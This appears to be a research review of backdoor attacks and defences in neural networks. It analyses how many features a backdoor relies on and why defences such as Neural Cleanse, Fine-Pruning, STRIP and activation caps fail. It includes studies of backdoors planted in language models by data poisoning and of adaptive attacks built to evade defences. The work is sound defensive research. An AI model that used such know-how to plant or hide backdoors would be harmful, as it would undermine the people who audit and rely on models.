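| Detection in BadActs | No, it works better with many | Yes, in each neuron's activation |
| Detection in MMDF | No | Yes, in the effect on the margin |
| Cognitive Distillation | Yes, in pixels | Only in total |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | No, except in its pruning step | Only in total |

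Caps need backdoor neurons to be both few and unusually strong, because a capped neuron still contributes up to its bound. If backdoor neurons stay within their normal range, the cap removes nothing. If they exceed it but are numerous, their capped contributions can still add up to enough for the backdoor to succeed, as in the additive model. MMAC's bounds also limit the margin directly, so it may tolerate somewhat more backdoor neurons than the additive model implies.

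Cognitive Distillation (2023) makes its assumption about the input instead of the network. It looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's prediction, and assumes that this part will be small if the image contains a trigger.

None of the pruning and capping methods requires the trigger to cover only a few pixels. They worked against WaNet's warping, and UNIT also worked against SIG's stripes, though both triggers can alter most of a picture. Those backdoors may still have depended on a minority of neurons. The attack success rates don't show whether they did, because a defence may also succeed by disturbing weights or activations that the backdoor depends on, even if there are many of them.

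## Measurements of how many features carry a backdoor

Measuring how many features a backdoor uses requires sorting a trained network's features into clean and backdoor features and counting both groups. Researchers have come close to doing this in image classifiers, language models and vision transformers, but their figures depend heavily on how they sort the features.

### Splitting the last layer with a mask

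*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BTI-DBF, a method for trigger inversion, which means reconstructing the trigger from the network itself. BTI-DBF sorts the features that the network computes just before its final classification step. Earlier inversion methods started by searching for backdoor features, which is difficult for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target class. BTI-DBF starts with the clean features instead, because the defender usually has some clean pictures.

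Let *g*(*x*) be the features that the network computes for a picture *x*. The defender gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and the list of weights is the mask, *m*. Multiplying the features by *m* keeps those with weights near 1, and multiplying by 1 − *m* keeps the rest. Using clean pictures, the defender adjusts the mask to minimise

L(m · g(x)) − L((1 − m) · g(x)),

where *L* is the classification loss. The loss is close to 0 for confident, correct predictions and about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) if the network gives ten classes equal probability. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to classify a clean picture, and the leftover features should fail to do so. The mask therefore selects clean features, and the leftover features are the candidates for the backdoor.

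The defender then trains a second network to make small changes to clean pictures. These changes are meant to barely affect the clean features but alter the leftover ones as much as possible, so they should resemble the trigger. To remove the backdoor, the defender trains the original network on the altered pictures with their correct labels.

Xu and colleagues, who developed BAN, point out a flaw in this objective. A mask with every weight at 1 keeps all the evidence for the right class, so the first loss is low. It also leaves the final layer with only zeros in the second term, so the second loss is high. The search therefore tends towards a full mask even if many features have nothing to do with the ordinary task. BAN adds a penalty on the mask's size:

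L(m · g(x)) − L((1 − m) · g(x)) + λ · (sum of m).

BAN also adds noise to the neurons, in the following procedure:

1. Change each neuron's weights and bias by up to 30% (the limit for CIFAR-10), choosing the changes that make the network do worst on clean pictures.
2. Learn a mask with the penalised objective.
3. Run clean pictures through the noisy network, using only the leftover features.
4. Flag the network if its wrong predictions concentrate on one class.

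The idea is that noise in clean neurons spreads errors over all classes, whereas noise in backdoor neurons pushes predictions towards the target class.

### What the mask sizes mean

For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues applied the mask to 512 channels at 16 positions each, so it has 8,192 weights. They report its total size with and without the penalty, along with the loss when the network uses only the leftover features:

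| Attack | Mask size, no penalty | Mask size, with penalty | Leftover loss, no penalty | Leftover loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8,054 (98%) | 2,259 (28%) | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| Blend | 8,118 (99%) | 2,085 (25%) | 2.22 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 7,703 (94%) | 7,401 (90%) | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 7,895 (96%) | 7,899 (96%) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Bpp | 7,260 (89%) | 7,148 (87%) | 2.78 | 2.80 |

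IAD uses a different trigger for each picture, and Bpp reduces the number of colours in a picture.

The mask size depends on the penalty, so it is not a reliable count of clean features. If it were, the BadNets backdoor would occupy 2% of the features without the penalty and 72% with it, in a network with the same clean accuracy and attack success rate. With the penalty, the 28% of features that the mask keeps classify clean pictures well, with a loss of 0.21, but the other 72% do almost as well, with a loss of 0.26. Most of the evidence in that 72% must therefore be clean too. The network has more clean evidence than it needs, and the penalty makes the mask drop the surplus.

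Without the penalty, the leftover BadNets features perform badly, but this is weak evidence that they carry a backdoor. The final layer receives almost no signal in that case, and a ten-class network with no information about the class has a loss of about 2.3.

The figures for WaNet, IAD and Bpp are more informative because they hardly depend on the penalty. Between 4% and 13% of the mask is left over, which fits a clean majority at this layer. However, the losses for the leftover features in WaNet and IAD are close to 2.3, so those features may be useless for the ordinary task. Only Bpp's loss is clearly higher, which means its leftover features favour wrong classes.

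There are other reasons not to treat the mask size as a count. The weights can take any value between 0 and 1, so a total of 4,096 could mean that half of the features have a weight of 1 or that all of them have a weight of 0.5. Each channel also appears 16 times, once for each position.

A more serious problem is that the defender learns the mask from clean pictures alone. A feature that is zero unless the trigger is present contributes nothing to either loss, whatever its weight. Its weight stays at its initial value if there is no penalty. A penalty reduces it to zero, along with the weights of all features that do nothing. The mask is therefore least informative about the features that serve only the backdoor.

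The result can also change abruptly with the strength of the penalty. In one CIFAR-10 example, Xu and colleagues found these sizes:

| λ | Mask size | Loss using the mask | Loss using the leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,189 | 0.27 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | 8,055 | 0.21 | 2.27 |
| 0.7 | 7,898 | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| 0.8 | 597 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.33 | 0.28 |

As λ rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the apparent share of clean features falls from 96% to 7%, and BAN's default of 0.75 is in the middle of this drop. The scale of λ is also unclear. In the formula as printed, a full mask would add a penalty of about 819 at λ = 0.1, far more than any possible gain from the two losses, yet the mask stayed full. The experiments presumably used a scaled-down penalty or stopped the search before it reached the minimum.

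A BadNets backdoor was also much easier to separate from the clean features when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data, although the attack worked almost equally well at all three poison levels tested. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.69% of the time and the leftover features had a loss of 0.17, so they still classified clean pictures well. With 10% poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and the leftover loss was 2.06. With 50% poisoned, the loss was 4.27.

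### Detecting backdoors with the mask

BAN detects backdoors well even though its mask doesn't count the features that carry them. Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks of three designs, either clean or backdoored by one of five attacks, with 20 networks for each combination. BAN was right in 97.2% of cases, compared with 86.4% for BTI-DBF with the size penalty and 60.6% for Neural Cleanse. In ResNet-18, one of the three designs, Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small trigger in the pixels, found all the BadNets and Blend backdoors but none of the IAD or Bpp backdoors.

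The size penalty greatly improved BTI-DBF's detection. In ResNet-18, the original version found 5 of 20 BadNets backdoors, none of 20 Blend backdoors and 7 of 20 WaNet backdoors. With the penalty, it found 18, 20 and 18. So a penalty can improve detection without making the mask size a meaningful count.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Xu, Huang and colleagues, who report that BTI-DBF identified the target class in every trial for the same three attacks. Their test was different, because they already knew that each network had a backdoor and checked whether the reconstructed trigger made the network assign pictures to the target class. Still, the mask must have helped in their experiments, because replacing it with zeros lowered the success rate from 100% to 68% for BadNets, 42% for Blend and 24% for WaNet.

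In a separate check, *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF reconstructed the BadNets trigger well, but that its version of the Blend trigger differed greatly from the real one. This supports BAN's criticism for Blend but not for BadNets. Results for removing the Blend backdoor also conflict. BTI-DBF reduced the attack's success rate to 7.92% in the original experiments, but left it at 100% when Xu and colleagues tested it.

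### Sorting directions in language models

Zeng and colleagues sorted learned directions instead of channels. They planted backdoors in three language models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) of 7 to 9 billion parameters each, using three datasets, three kinds of trigger, and both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, for a total of 54 combinations. For each combination, they compared a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger.

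They first measured how far each change moves the margin of the target label over the original label. In one dirty-label attack on Gemma, the trigger was a natural phrase and the data came from AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. Adding the trigger to a clean model's input moved the margin by 0.5, and poisoning the model moved it by about 0 on ordinary inputs. Together they moved it by 18.7, so 18.2 of the shift, or 97%, appeared only when the trigger and the poisoned weights were combined.

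To see which directions produce this shift, Zeng and colleagues ranked them by the change in their contribution between a clean model on ordinary inputs and a poisoned model on triggered ones. They generally kept the top 60 in each combination and assigned each direction to the first type that fits:

1. **Interaction:** its average activation in the poisoned model with the trigger is more than twice the highest average in the other three conditions.
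2. **Weight-modified:** its average activation in the poisoned model is more than twice that in the clean model, and it is active both with and without the trigger.
3. **Suppressed:** its average activation over the other three conditions is more than twice that in the poisoned model with the trigger, where it is close to zero.
4. **Mixed:** it fits none of the other types.

Each comparison includes an allowance of 0.5 or a tenth of the direction's average activation, whichever is larger, so that a change from one tiny activation to another doesn't count.

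The counts for AG News, added up over the three models and three triggers, are:

| Type | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 263 (49%) | 127 (24%) |
| Suppressed | 134 (25%) | 110 (20%) |
| Mixed | 114 (21%) | 257 (48%) |
| Weight-modified | 29 (5%) | 46 (9%) |
| Total | 540 | 540 |

The pattern is the same on the other datasets. Interaction was the most common type in all 27 dirty-label combinations, and mixed was the most common in all 27 clean-label ones.

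These shares cover only the top-ranked directions. For Gemma, 60 directions are less than 0.05% of the roughly 131,000 in the set. The ranking also favours directions whose contribution changes under the attack, so it would leave out a direction that serves the ordinary task and does not respond to the trigger. The counts therefore indicate what kinds of direction the backdoor uses, but not whether clean directions outnumber them.

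The suppressed directions are also hard to classify as either clean or backdoor features. One of them had an average activation of zero in the poisoned model with the trigger and between 13 and 16 in the other three conditions. Losing this activation moved the margin by 5.47, more than the 4.34 from the clear-cut backdoor direction described earlier. The direction normally acts as a clean feature, but the backdoor works partly by switching it off. In the additive model of a backdoor, this lowers the clean total instead of raising the backdoor's contribution.

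The mixed type is even harder to interpret because it contains every direction that fails the other tests. The earlier example counts as mixed only because its average activation in the poisoned model with the trigger, 52.9, is less than twice its highest average elsewhere, 28.7. If the rule required a factor of 1.5, one of the values Zeng and colleagues tried, it would count as interaction even after the allowance.

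Zeng and colleagues varied the factor and the minimum allowance, and in every test found more interaction directions in dirty-label attacks and more mixed ones in clean-label attacks. This supports the general contrast between the two kinds of attack, but the percentages seem much less reliable. For dirty-label attacks on Llama, the share of interaction directions rose from 48.7% to 95.9% when the minimum allowance went from 0.5 to 1. A larger allowance makes the interaction test stricter, so the share should have fallen or stayed the same. Either the selected directions changed between the tests, or not all the figures were calculated using the published rule.

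Zeng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a limited set of directions matters. They replaced the activations of suspicious directions with those of a reference model, a method they call clamping. They chose the directions whose average activation on the inputs to be protected differed most from that on a small set of clean inputs, so they didn't need to know the trigger. With a clean model trained for the same task as the reference, the attack success rate fell to at most 15.4% in all 54 combinations. With only the publicly available base model, it fell to at most 28.2%.

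Clean accuracy changed little in most cases, so the backdoor depended on directions that were mostly unnecessary for the ordinary task, or whose normal activations were enough for it. But Zeng and colleagues reported the lowest attack success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. A defender who already has a clean model for the same task could also use that model instead.

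The contrast between interaction and mixed directions may explain why defences often work against only one kind of attack. On Llama, the defence BEEAR left an average attack success rate of 17.3% for dirty-label attacks and about 90% for clean-label ones, while RepGuard, another defence, left 91.7% for dirty-label attacks and 30.6% for clean-label ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that BEEAR depends on separable backdoor features, while RepGuard is better suited to features that the backdoor shares with normal computation. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the mixture of feature types on its own, so other differences between the attacks could also be responsible.

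### One direction in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch with a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers update the tokens by passing information between them. The model makes its prediction from an extra summary token, which collects information from the whole image.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a single direction that represents the trigger. They ran the same pictures through a backdoored model with and without the trigger, and averaged the differences in the activations at each layer:

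r = average of (activations with the trigger − activations without it).

They then tested whether this direction controls the backdoor. In one test, they added *r* to the activations for clean pictures at one layer. Across 33 backdoored models, adding it to every token made the models assign 93.7% of the pictures to the target class, compared with 67.6% when they added it only to the summary token.

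A second test removed the direction from the weights. If *W* is a matrix of weights that writes to the tokens, and *r* has length 1, the new weights are

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

The layer's output then has no component along *r* but is unchanged in perpendicular directions. Making this change to the initial embedding layer and every later layer that writes to the tokens reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The attack success rate fell below 5% for every attack except Blend on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

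Removing *r* was usually enough to disable the backdoor with little harm to the ordinary task. This is strong evidence that these backdoors depend on a narrow part of the activation space. The existence of *r* alone isn't surprising, because averaging the differences always produces one direction. The method requires knowing the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues don't present it as a defence.

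The number of features also depends on the layer. In the early layers, adding *r* to the summary token had little effect, but adding it to all tokens often worked for triggers with a fixed pattern. Karayalçin and colleagues explain this with the example of a Blend trigger that overlays a picture of Hello Kitty. Each patch contains a different part of the picture, so the model has to detect different features in different patches. Later layers combine this information, and adding *r* to the summary token alone became much more effective over the span of two or three layers. A backdoor that uses many features early in the network can therefore depend on a single direction later.

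### Is the number of backdoor features well defined?

The number of features that carry a backdoor depends on which units are counted. Suppose a token is represented by the values of 768 neurons, which vary independently on clean inputs with a standard deviation of 1. If a trigger moves the token by 20 along a direction spread evenly over all 768 neurons, each value changes by 20/√768, or about 0.72. A test that looks for individual neurons more than three standard deviations from their normal values would usually miss this change, even though it is 20 standard deviations when measured along the trigger's direction.

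The same backdoor uses 768 weak features if each neuron counts as a feature, but one very strong feature if each direction does. Clean features may have no majority among the neurons, because every neuron takes part in the backdoor. But the backdoor occupies only one direction, which leaves the 767 directions perpendicular to it free for the ordinary task.

Some units are more natural to count than others. In convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, each ReLU acts on one neuron at a time, which is a good reason to count neurons or channels. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that features in a transformer's tokens don't necessarily line up with individual neurons, so searching for a set of backdoor neurons is less principled there. Sparse autoencoders provide another set of units, but researchers choose how many directions it contains. Zeng and colleagues tried sets of about 16,000 and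 131,000 directions for Gemma, and the shares of the four types differed between the two.

One way to avoid choosing units is to count the fewest directions whose removal makes the attack fail. For most of the vision transformers, that number is one. A fair comparison would also count only the directions that the ordinary task needs, which may be few too. If a ten-class network has a linear final layer, the differences between its class scores depend on at most nine directions in that layer's input. The trigger can change the prediction only through these same directions, so the backdoor doesn't need a separate one at that layer, even if earlier layers have a direction that responds only to the trigger.

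Even this count applies only to a particular trigger. A backdoored network can respond to patterns other than the one the attacker used, which is why Xu, Huang and colleagues compare reconstructed triggers by their effect on features instead of their appearance. Karayalçin and colleagues also cite a finding that adversarial examples (inputs with small changes calculated to mislead a network) can reactivate a backdoor after a defence has apparently removed it. An alternative trigger that reaches the target class through another direction can still work after *r* is removed. The drop to 6.7% was for the original triggers, so it doesn't rule this out.

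## Experiments in which the backdoor uses many features or shares them with the clean task

A defence that searches for a few unusually strong features can miss a backdoor if the backdoor uses too many features, if each feature is too weak to stand out, or if the clean task uses the same features. Experiments rarely change one of these conditions alone, because a backdoor that uses more features usually relies less on each one.

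### One trigger feature or two

Høyheim and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, using network traffic, though the difference they tested is small. They trained two backdoored networks to classify records as benign or malicious from 121 input values. The trigger was an unusual value of a single input, the highest time-to-live in the record, in one network, and a pair of unusual values, for the highest and lowest time-to-live, in the other. The poison fraction was 1% in both.

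To find the backdoor, the detection method took the records that the network classified as benign and calculated how much each input contributed to the score (the input's value times the slope of the score with respect to that input). It grouped records with similar contributions, then compared each group's average contributions with those of the largest group, which should represent ordinary traffic. An input whose average contribution differs sharply between groups may carry a trigger.

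The repair uses active paths. A path is a chain of weights from an input to the output, usually through several neurons. It is active for a record if every neuron on it has a positive output, since a ReLU at zero passes nothing on. Høyheim and colleagues found the paths that were active more than 50 times in the suspicious group and, without retraining the network, zeroed the weights through which the suspect input enters those paths.

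| Accuracy on malicious traffic | One trigger feature | Two trigger features |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger, before repair | 5.19% | 0.00% |
| With the trigger, after repair | 90.91% | 90.48% |
| Without the trigger, before repair | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Without the trigger, after repair | 90.91% | 90.91% |

The repair worked about equally well in both networks. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 10,000 records, 231 of them malicious, so the difference between 90.91% and 90.48% is one record.

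Detection was harder when the trigger used two features. Høyheim and colleagues note that the contributions that revealed the trigger were smaller, and that their method may be less robust when a trigger uses several features. Their grouping also left more triggered records in the main group, 430 of 3,573 (12%) compared with 3 of 3,236 when the trigger used one feature.

The additive model predicts a change in this direction. If all clean features contribute equally, a single trigger feature out of 121 must contribute more than 120 times as much as a clean one, while two trigger features must each contribute more than 59.5 times as much. The signal therefore weakened because each trigger feature needed to contribute less, even though clean features still made up more than 98% of the total.

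Høyheim and colleagues caution that they used one synthetic dataset and that the weaker signal may be specific to these two backdoors. They also planted the backdoors themselves, and their method works only on data that contain the trigger. An experiment with 10, 30 and 60 trigger features would test the assumption much better.

### Triggers that cover more of the picture

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, varied the size of the trigger over a wider range. They planted backdoors in networks that classify traffic signs and compared their own detection method, NeuronInspect, with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger for every class. Both methods give a network an anomaly index based on how far its most unusual class lies from the median, and an index above 2 indicates a backdoor. For one pattern in the bottom right corner, and for a translucent trigger over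 the whole picture, the results were:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | NeuronInspect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| 6 by 6 pixels | 2.82 | 3.21 |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 2.73 | 3.88 |
| 12 by 12 pixels | 2.44 | 3.69 |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 1.89 | 3.54 |
| Translucent, whole picture | 1.44 | 2.24 |

Huang and colleagues tried two patterns in two positions. Neural Cleanse missed the 14-by-14 patch all four times, and NeuronInspect found the target class every time. If the images were 32 pixels wide, as is usual for this dataset, the patch covered 19% of each image, so Neural Cleanse failed even though clean pixels outnumbered trigger pixels by about four to one. Neural Cleanse needs the trigger for the target class to be much smaller than those it reconstructs for other classes, which is a stronger condition than a majority of clean pixels. A large patch also hides evidence for the true class,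 so Huang and colleagues expect the reconstruction to be less accurate.

With the translucent trigger, the index from Neural Cleanse was almost the same as for a clean network. The number of pixels the trigger covers may not fully explain this, because Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by adding up its opacity at each pixel. If the overlay replaced a tenth of each pixel's value, it would count as about 102 pixels in a 32-by-32 picture, roughly the same as a 10-by-10 patch, which Neural Cleanse did find. The search may have had trouble reconstructing a faint pattern, even one with a small total size.

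NeuronInspect looks for backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. For each class, it uses clean pictures to make heatmaps of the pixels that would raise the class's score, and measures how much each map highlights, how smooth it is and how little it changes from picture to picture. The target class should have a compact, smooth map that stays much the same. Only the last property seems well suited to a trigger that covers the whole picture. In a test with a patch, it was also the only one that gave an index above 2 on its own (2.9), though it wrongly flagged two other classes as well. Huang and colleagues did not repeat this test with the translucent trigger, and an index of 2.24 is only just above the threshold. The detection still shows that a backdoor that is hard to find by searching for a small trigger can be detectable in other ways.

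### Weak activations and shared channels

The faint chessboard trigger that Wang and colleagues used against activation caps also covers the whole picture. They compared several defences on this trigger and on an ordinary patch:

| Defence | Success rate, patch | Success rate, chessboard | Clean accuracy, chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 99.26% | 91.26% |
| MMBM | 1.49% | 81.77% | 88.48% |
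| MMAC | 2.21% | 26.19% | 87.92% |
| Fine-Pruning | 86.49% | 55.53% | 90.73% |
| NAD | 5.52% | 2.92% | 81.28% |
| I-BAU | 2.45% | 3.16% | 89.62% |

MMBM is an earlier activation-capping method that penalises large activations directly, while MMAC chooses its bounds to limit the network's margins. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and trains the original to imitate it. I-BAU searches for a small change to each image that fools the network, then trains the network to resist these changes.

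NAD and I-BAU removed the chessboard backdoor about as well as they removed the patch, so it is not unusually hard to remove in general. It is hard to remove with caps because each channel responds too weakly. Wang and colleagues' plot of each channel's highest activation shows much larger increases for the patch. The chessboard presumably affects many channels, since small increases changed 99% of predictions, but Wang and colleagues don't report the number of channels. The comparison between defences is somewhat uneven because the caps had 50 clean pictures, I-BAU 100 and NAD 200.

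The plot by Wang and colleagues also shows that clean and triggered pictures strongly activate some of the same channels. They use this to explain why Fine-Pruning did badly on the patch. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, so it leaves neurons that both tasks use. A cap can still work on a shared neuron if the trigger drives its activation above the normal range, and the caps did work on the patch. MMBM failed on the chessboard because that trigger's activations were weak, even though it covers far more pixels than the patch.

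### Triggers that need several parts together

An attacker can also use a trigger whose parts have no effect on their own. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tested five defences on nine backdoors. One of these backdoors, in a CIFAR-10 network, activates only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square.

This backdoor defeated ABS, which scans a network for a single neuron that can produce the target class by itself. Veldanda and Garg give no figures for ABS and do not say how many neurons the backdoor needed. They could test ABS only on this backdoor because the available program works only on CIFAR-10 networks of one design. A backdoor that needs two neurons would be enough to break the assumption behind ABS. The scan can fail when no single neuron has a strong enough effect, even if backdoor neurons are far from a majority.

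The table gives their results for this trigger and three others. For Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, it shows the attack success rate after the defence. STRIP screens inputs by blending each one with other pictures and treating it as triggered if the prediction stays the same. Its column shows the share of triggered inputs it let through when set to reject 3% of clean ones.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | STRIP, missed |
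|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle and square | 99.9% | 99.62% | 99.82% | 22.22% |
| Sunglasses on a face | 99.98% | 95.97% | 38.09% | 10.34% |
| Colour filter over the whole picture | 90.06% | 45.5% | 28.99% | 99.95% |
| Post-it note on a traffic sign | 99.82% | 99.69% | 12.39% | 100% |

For the two-shape and sunglasses triggers, Veldanda and Garg gave Neural Cleanse the target class, which a defender would normally not know. Neural Cleanse still had almost no effect on the two-shape trigger. It searches for one small, connected pattern, so two separate shapes violate its assumption even if they cover few pixels. A search may also get little guidance when the parts of a trigger have no effect on their own, as in the theoretical example where the ReLU unit needs all four patches.

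Neural Cleanse partly removed the sunglasses backdoor, although the triggers it reconstructed had the wrong size, shape and colour. Another defence, which models a range of possible triggers, cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.88%. But Veldanda and Garg had to give it information about the trigger, and it lowered clean accuracy from 97.89% to 77.64%.

Fine-Pruning and STRIP both failed against the Post-it note, a small, simple trigger, so size or complexity alone can't explain their failures on the other triggers. Neural Cleanse did best on the Post-it note, as its assumptions would suggest.

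Fine-Pruning had originally removed a sunglasses backdoor. Veldanda and Garg trained the same kind of network with the same trigger but different training settings, and Fine-Pruning no longer worked because clean pictures now activated the backdoor neurons too. This overlap likely explains some of Fine-Pruning's failures. Whether a backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task depends on training as well as on the trigger, so a defence that works on one network may fail on another with the same trigger.

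STRIP assumes instead that the trigger overrides everything else in the image. In one of the nine backdoors, the wrong label depends on the image's true class, so the network has to use the image's ordinary features as well as the trigger. STRIP missed 99.22% of the inputs containing that backdoor's trigger.

### Physical triggers that rely on natural features

Using real objects as triggers can make the two tasks overlap even more. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise the faces of ten volunteers, with objects such as sunglasses and fake beards as triggers. The attacker slightly alters some correctly labelled pictures of one person, so that the network later mistakes a particular second person for the first when the second person wears the object. The altered pictures don't show the object.

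Some triggers partly worked without poisoning. A clean network classified 26.21% of the pictures of one volunteer in sunglasses as a second volunteer, who wore black glasses in most of their training pictures. Adding 12 training pictures of the second volunteer in sunglasses raised this to 75.21%.

In a related test, Dao and colleagues added 23 such pictures and then removed the 34 pictures of the target person whose internal features most resembled those of the first volunteer in sunglasses. The success rate fell from 61.54% to 5.98%, whereas removing 34 pictures at random left it at 69.96%. Removing the added pictures can't account for all of the fall, since 5.98% is well below the clean network's 26.21%. The ordinary glasses, a clean feature that the network had learned as evidence for the target person, must also have contributed to the attack.

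The altered pictures also contain features of the person the attacker wants the network to misclassify. To show this, Dao and colleagues trained a network on data that included altered pictures labelled as that person but no genuine pictures of that person. The network still recognised the person in 75% of genuine pictures and didn't mistake any of 200 celebrities for them. The alterations were stronger than in the main experiments, so the 75% probably overstates how much the usual attack depends on such features.

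Dao and colleagues tested eight defences against an attack with a success rate of 99.7%. Four try to remove poisoned pictures before training:

| Defence | Poisoned pictures removed | Clean pictures removed | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 62.16% | 15.77% | 99.7% |
| SPECTRE | 72.97% | 19.50% | 99.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.30% | 19.77% | 0.0% |
| SCAN | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

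The percentages are consistent with a set of 37 poisoned pictures. If so, SPECTRE left 10 of them, enough to keep the attack at full strength, while Spectral Signatures left one. Dao and colleagues suggest that a few of the poisoned pictures account for most of the attack's effect. This makes it hard to attribute the failures of Activation Clustering and SPECTRE to any property of the backdoor's features, since both methods found most of the poisoned pictures. Spectral Signatures looks for pictures whose features line up with the direction in which the class varies most. That direction can involve every neuron, so the method does not need the backdoor to occupy only a few.

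The other four defences screen pictures when the network is in use:

| Defence | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation | 79.6% | 65.3% |
| STRIP | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| IBD-PSC | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Frequency-based detection | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Cognitive Distillation, which is based on the assumption that a triggered prediction depends on an unusually small part of the picture, flagged most triggered pictures but also 65.3% of clean ones. Dao and colleagues argue that the backdoor uses the trigger object together with natural facial features, so the relevant part is larger than for an ordinary trigger. The backdoor would then both share features with the clean task and use too many of them. This doesn't explain why the method flagged so many clean pictures, though. Recognising a face may itself depend on a small area. Dao and colleagues' heatmaps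 for a clean network concentrate on the eyes of one volunteer and the cheek of another. If clean predictions depend on areas as small as triggered ones do, the size of the area can't be used to detect a backdoor.

STRIP and IBD-PSC both assume that a backdoor prediction is more stable than an ordinary one when the defender disturbs the input or the network. Here both predictions depend on some of the same features, so a disturbance that breaks the ordinary prediction also breaks the backdoor one. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that these defences were meant for triggers that work on pictures of any class, so this is a hard test for them. Frequency-based detection also fails, because it looks for traces of digital editing and a real pair of sunglasses leaves none.

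### What natural triggers cost the attacker

Relying on natural features makes an attack less dependable. Dao and colleagues tested an attack using sunglasses on five pairs of volunteers, altering 10% of the target person's pictures. With fainter alterations, average success rates ranged from 0.0% to 98.0%. Stronger alterations raised them to between 97.8% and 100% but left visible marks on the pictures. Results could also vary greatly when they retrained the same network from a different random start.

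The attack did much worse with a tennis ball next to a cat, where its highest average success rate across five target animals was 36.3%. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses hide features the network needs to recognise a face, whereas a tennis ball leaves most of the cat visible. In the additive model, the sunglasses add backdoor evidence and also lower the clean contribution *c*, so less backdoor evidence is needed to change the prediction.

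The backdoor can also activate by accident. In one test with a fake beard, the network mistook 12.5% of pictures of other people wearing the beard for the target person. Objects that resembled the trigger also activated the backdoor in 50.8% of pictures of the intended person. Dao and colleagues reduced the mistakes about other people to 3.9%, but similar objects still activated the backdoor 49.7% of the time. A user might notice such errors, even though clean accuracy remained above 99%.

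### Attackers who know the defence

None of these attacks was designed specifically to defeat activation caps. Cheng and colleagues ran three adaptive tests of their cap, UNIT, against an attacker who knows how it works. All three used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network and a trigger stamped onto part of the image.

| The attacker's aim | Success rate before UNIT | Success rate after UNIT | Clean accuracy before UNIT |
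|---|---|---|---|
| Keep activations close to normal | 100% | 0.73% to 1.02% | 93.42% to 94.25% |
| Make the trigger work on one class only | 97.9% to 98.6% | 0.00% to 4.40% | 94.62% to 94.89% |
| Make only the exact trigger work | 100% | 0.86% to 1.06% | 94.64% to 94.99% |

An attacker can try to weaken each feature by keeping activations on triggered pictures close to those on clean pictures. At the highest setting, the squared difference between the two fell from 0.1108 to 0.0015, and clean accuracy fell by 1.42 percentage points. UNIT still reduced the attack's success rate to 0.90%. Cheng and colleagues explain that the small remaining differences were large enough for UNIT's bounds to clip.

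I doubt this settles the matter, because a small average difference doesn't mean the backdoor has spread out. If the measure is an average over neurons, 0.0015 could mean that every neuron differs by about 0.04, or that one in a thousand differs by about 1.2 and the rest don't differ. A network can also reduce the difference by making all its activations smaller and compensating in later layers, which leaves the trigger just as strong relative to clean features. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many neurons carried the backdoor or how large the differences were relative to normal activations. The test therefore shows that UNIT withstands this attacker, but not that it can stop a backdoor made of many weak features.

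In the other two tests, the attacker tried to make the backdoor share features with the ordinary task. In one, the trigger was meant to work only on pictures from one class, such as one kind of animal, so the network had to recognise the class as well as the trigger. This succeeded, as the trigger worked on only 2.06% to 3.20% of pictures from other classes. In the other, the network had to distinguish the exact trigger from noisy copies. This failed at the lowest noise level, where 99.98% of the noisy copies still activated the backdoor, but at the next level only 6.84% did.

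Cheng and colleagues argue that a backdoor needs large activations even when it relies on clean features, so capping activations can stop it without removing the neurons. The results are consistent with this, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much the backdoor shared with the clean task. A network could use separate neurons to detect the class and the trigger and combine their outputs later.

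Adap-Blend, which makes poisoned and clean pictures look alike inside the network, is a harder test of UNIT. After UNIT was applied, the attack still succeeded 47.64% of the time with 500 clean pictures, 15.03% with 2,500 and 18.39% with 5,000, so a shortage of clean data doesn't explain the success rate that remained at 2,500. Adap-Blend probably combines weak activations with shared features, and the experiment can't separate the two. The attack was also weaker before any defence, succeeding 82.80% of the time, compared with at least 97.96% for the other 13 attacks that Cheng and colleagues tested. UNIT still reduced Adap-Blend's success rate more than fine-tuning, which left 48.76%, and Neural Cleanse, which left 18.25%.

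Cheng and colleagues say that the clean-label attacks NARCISSUS and COMBAT change activations only subtly. If so, these attacks seem to be a clearer case in which each feature is too weak. UNIT did not fully remove them, and it lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 percentage points in both cases, about twice the intended drop.

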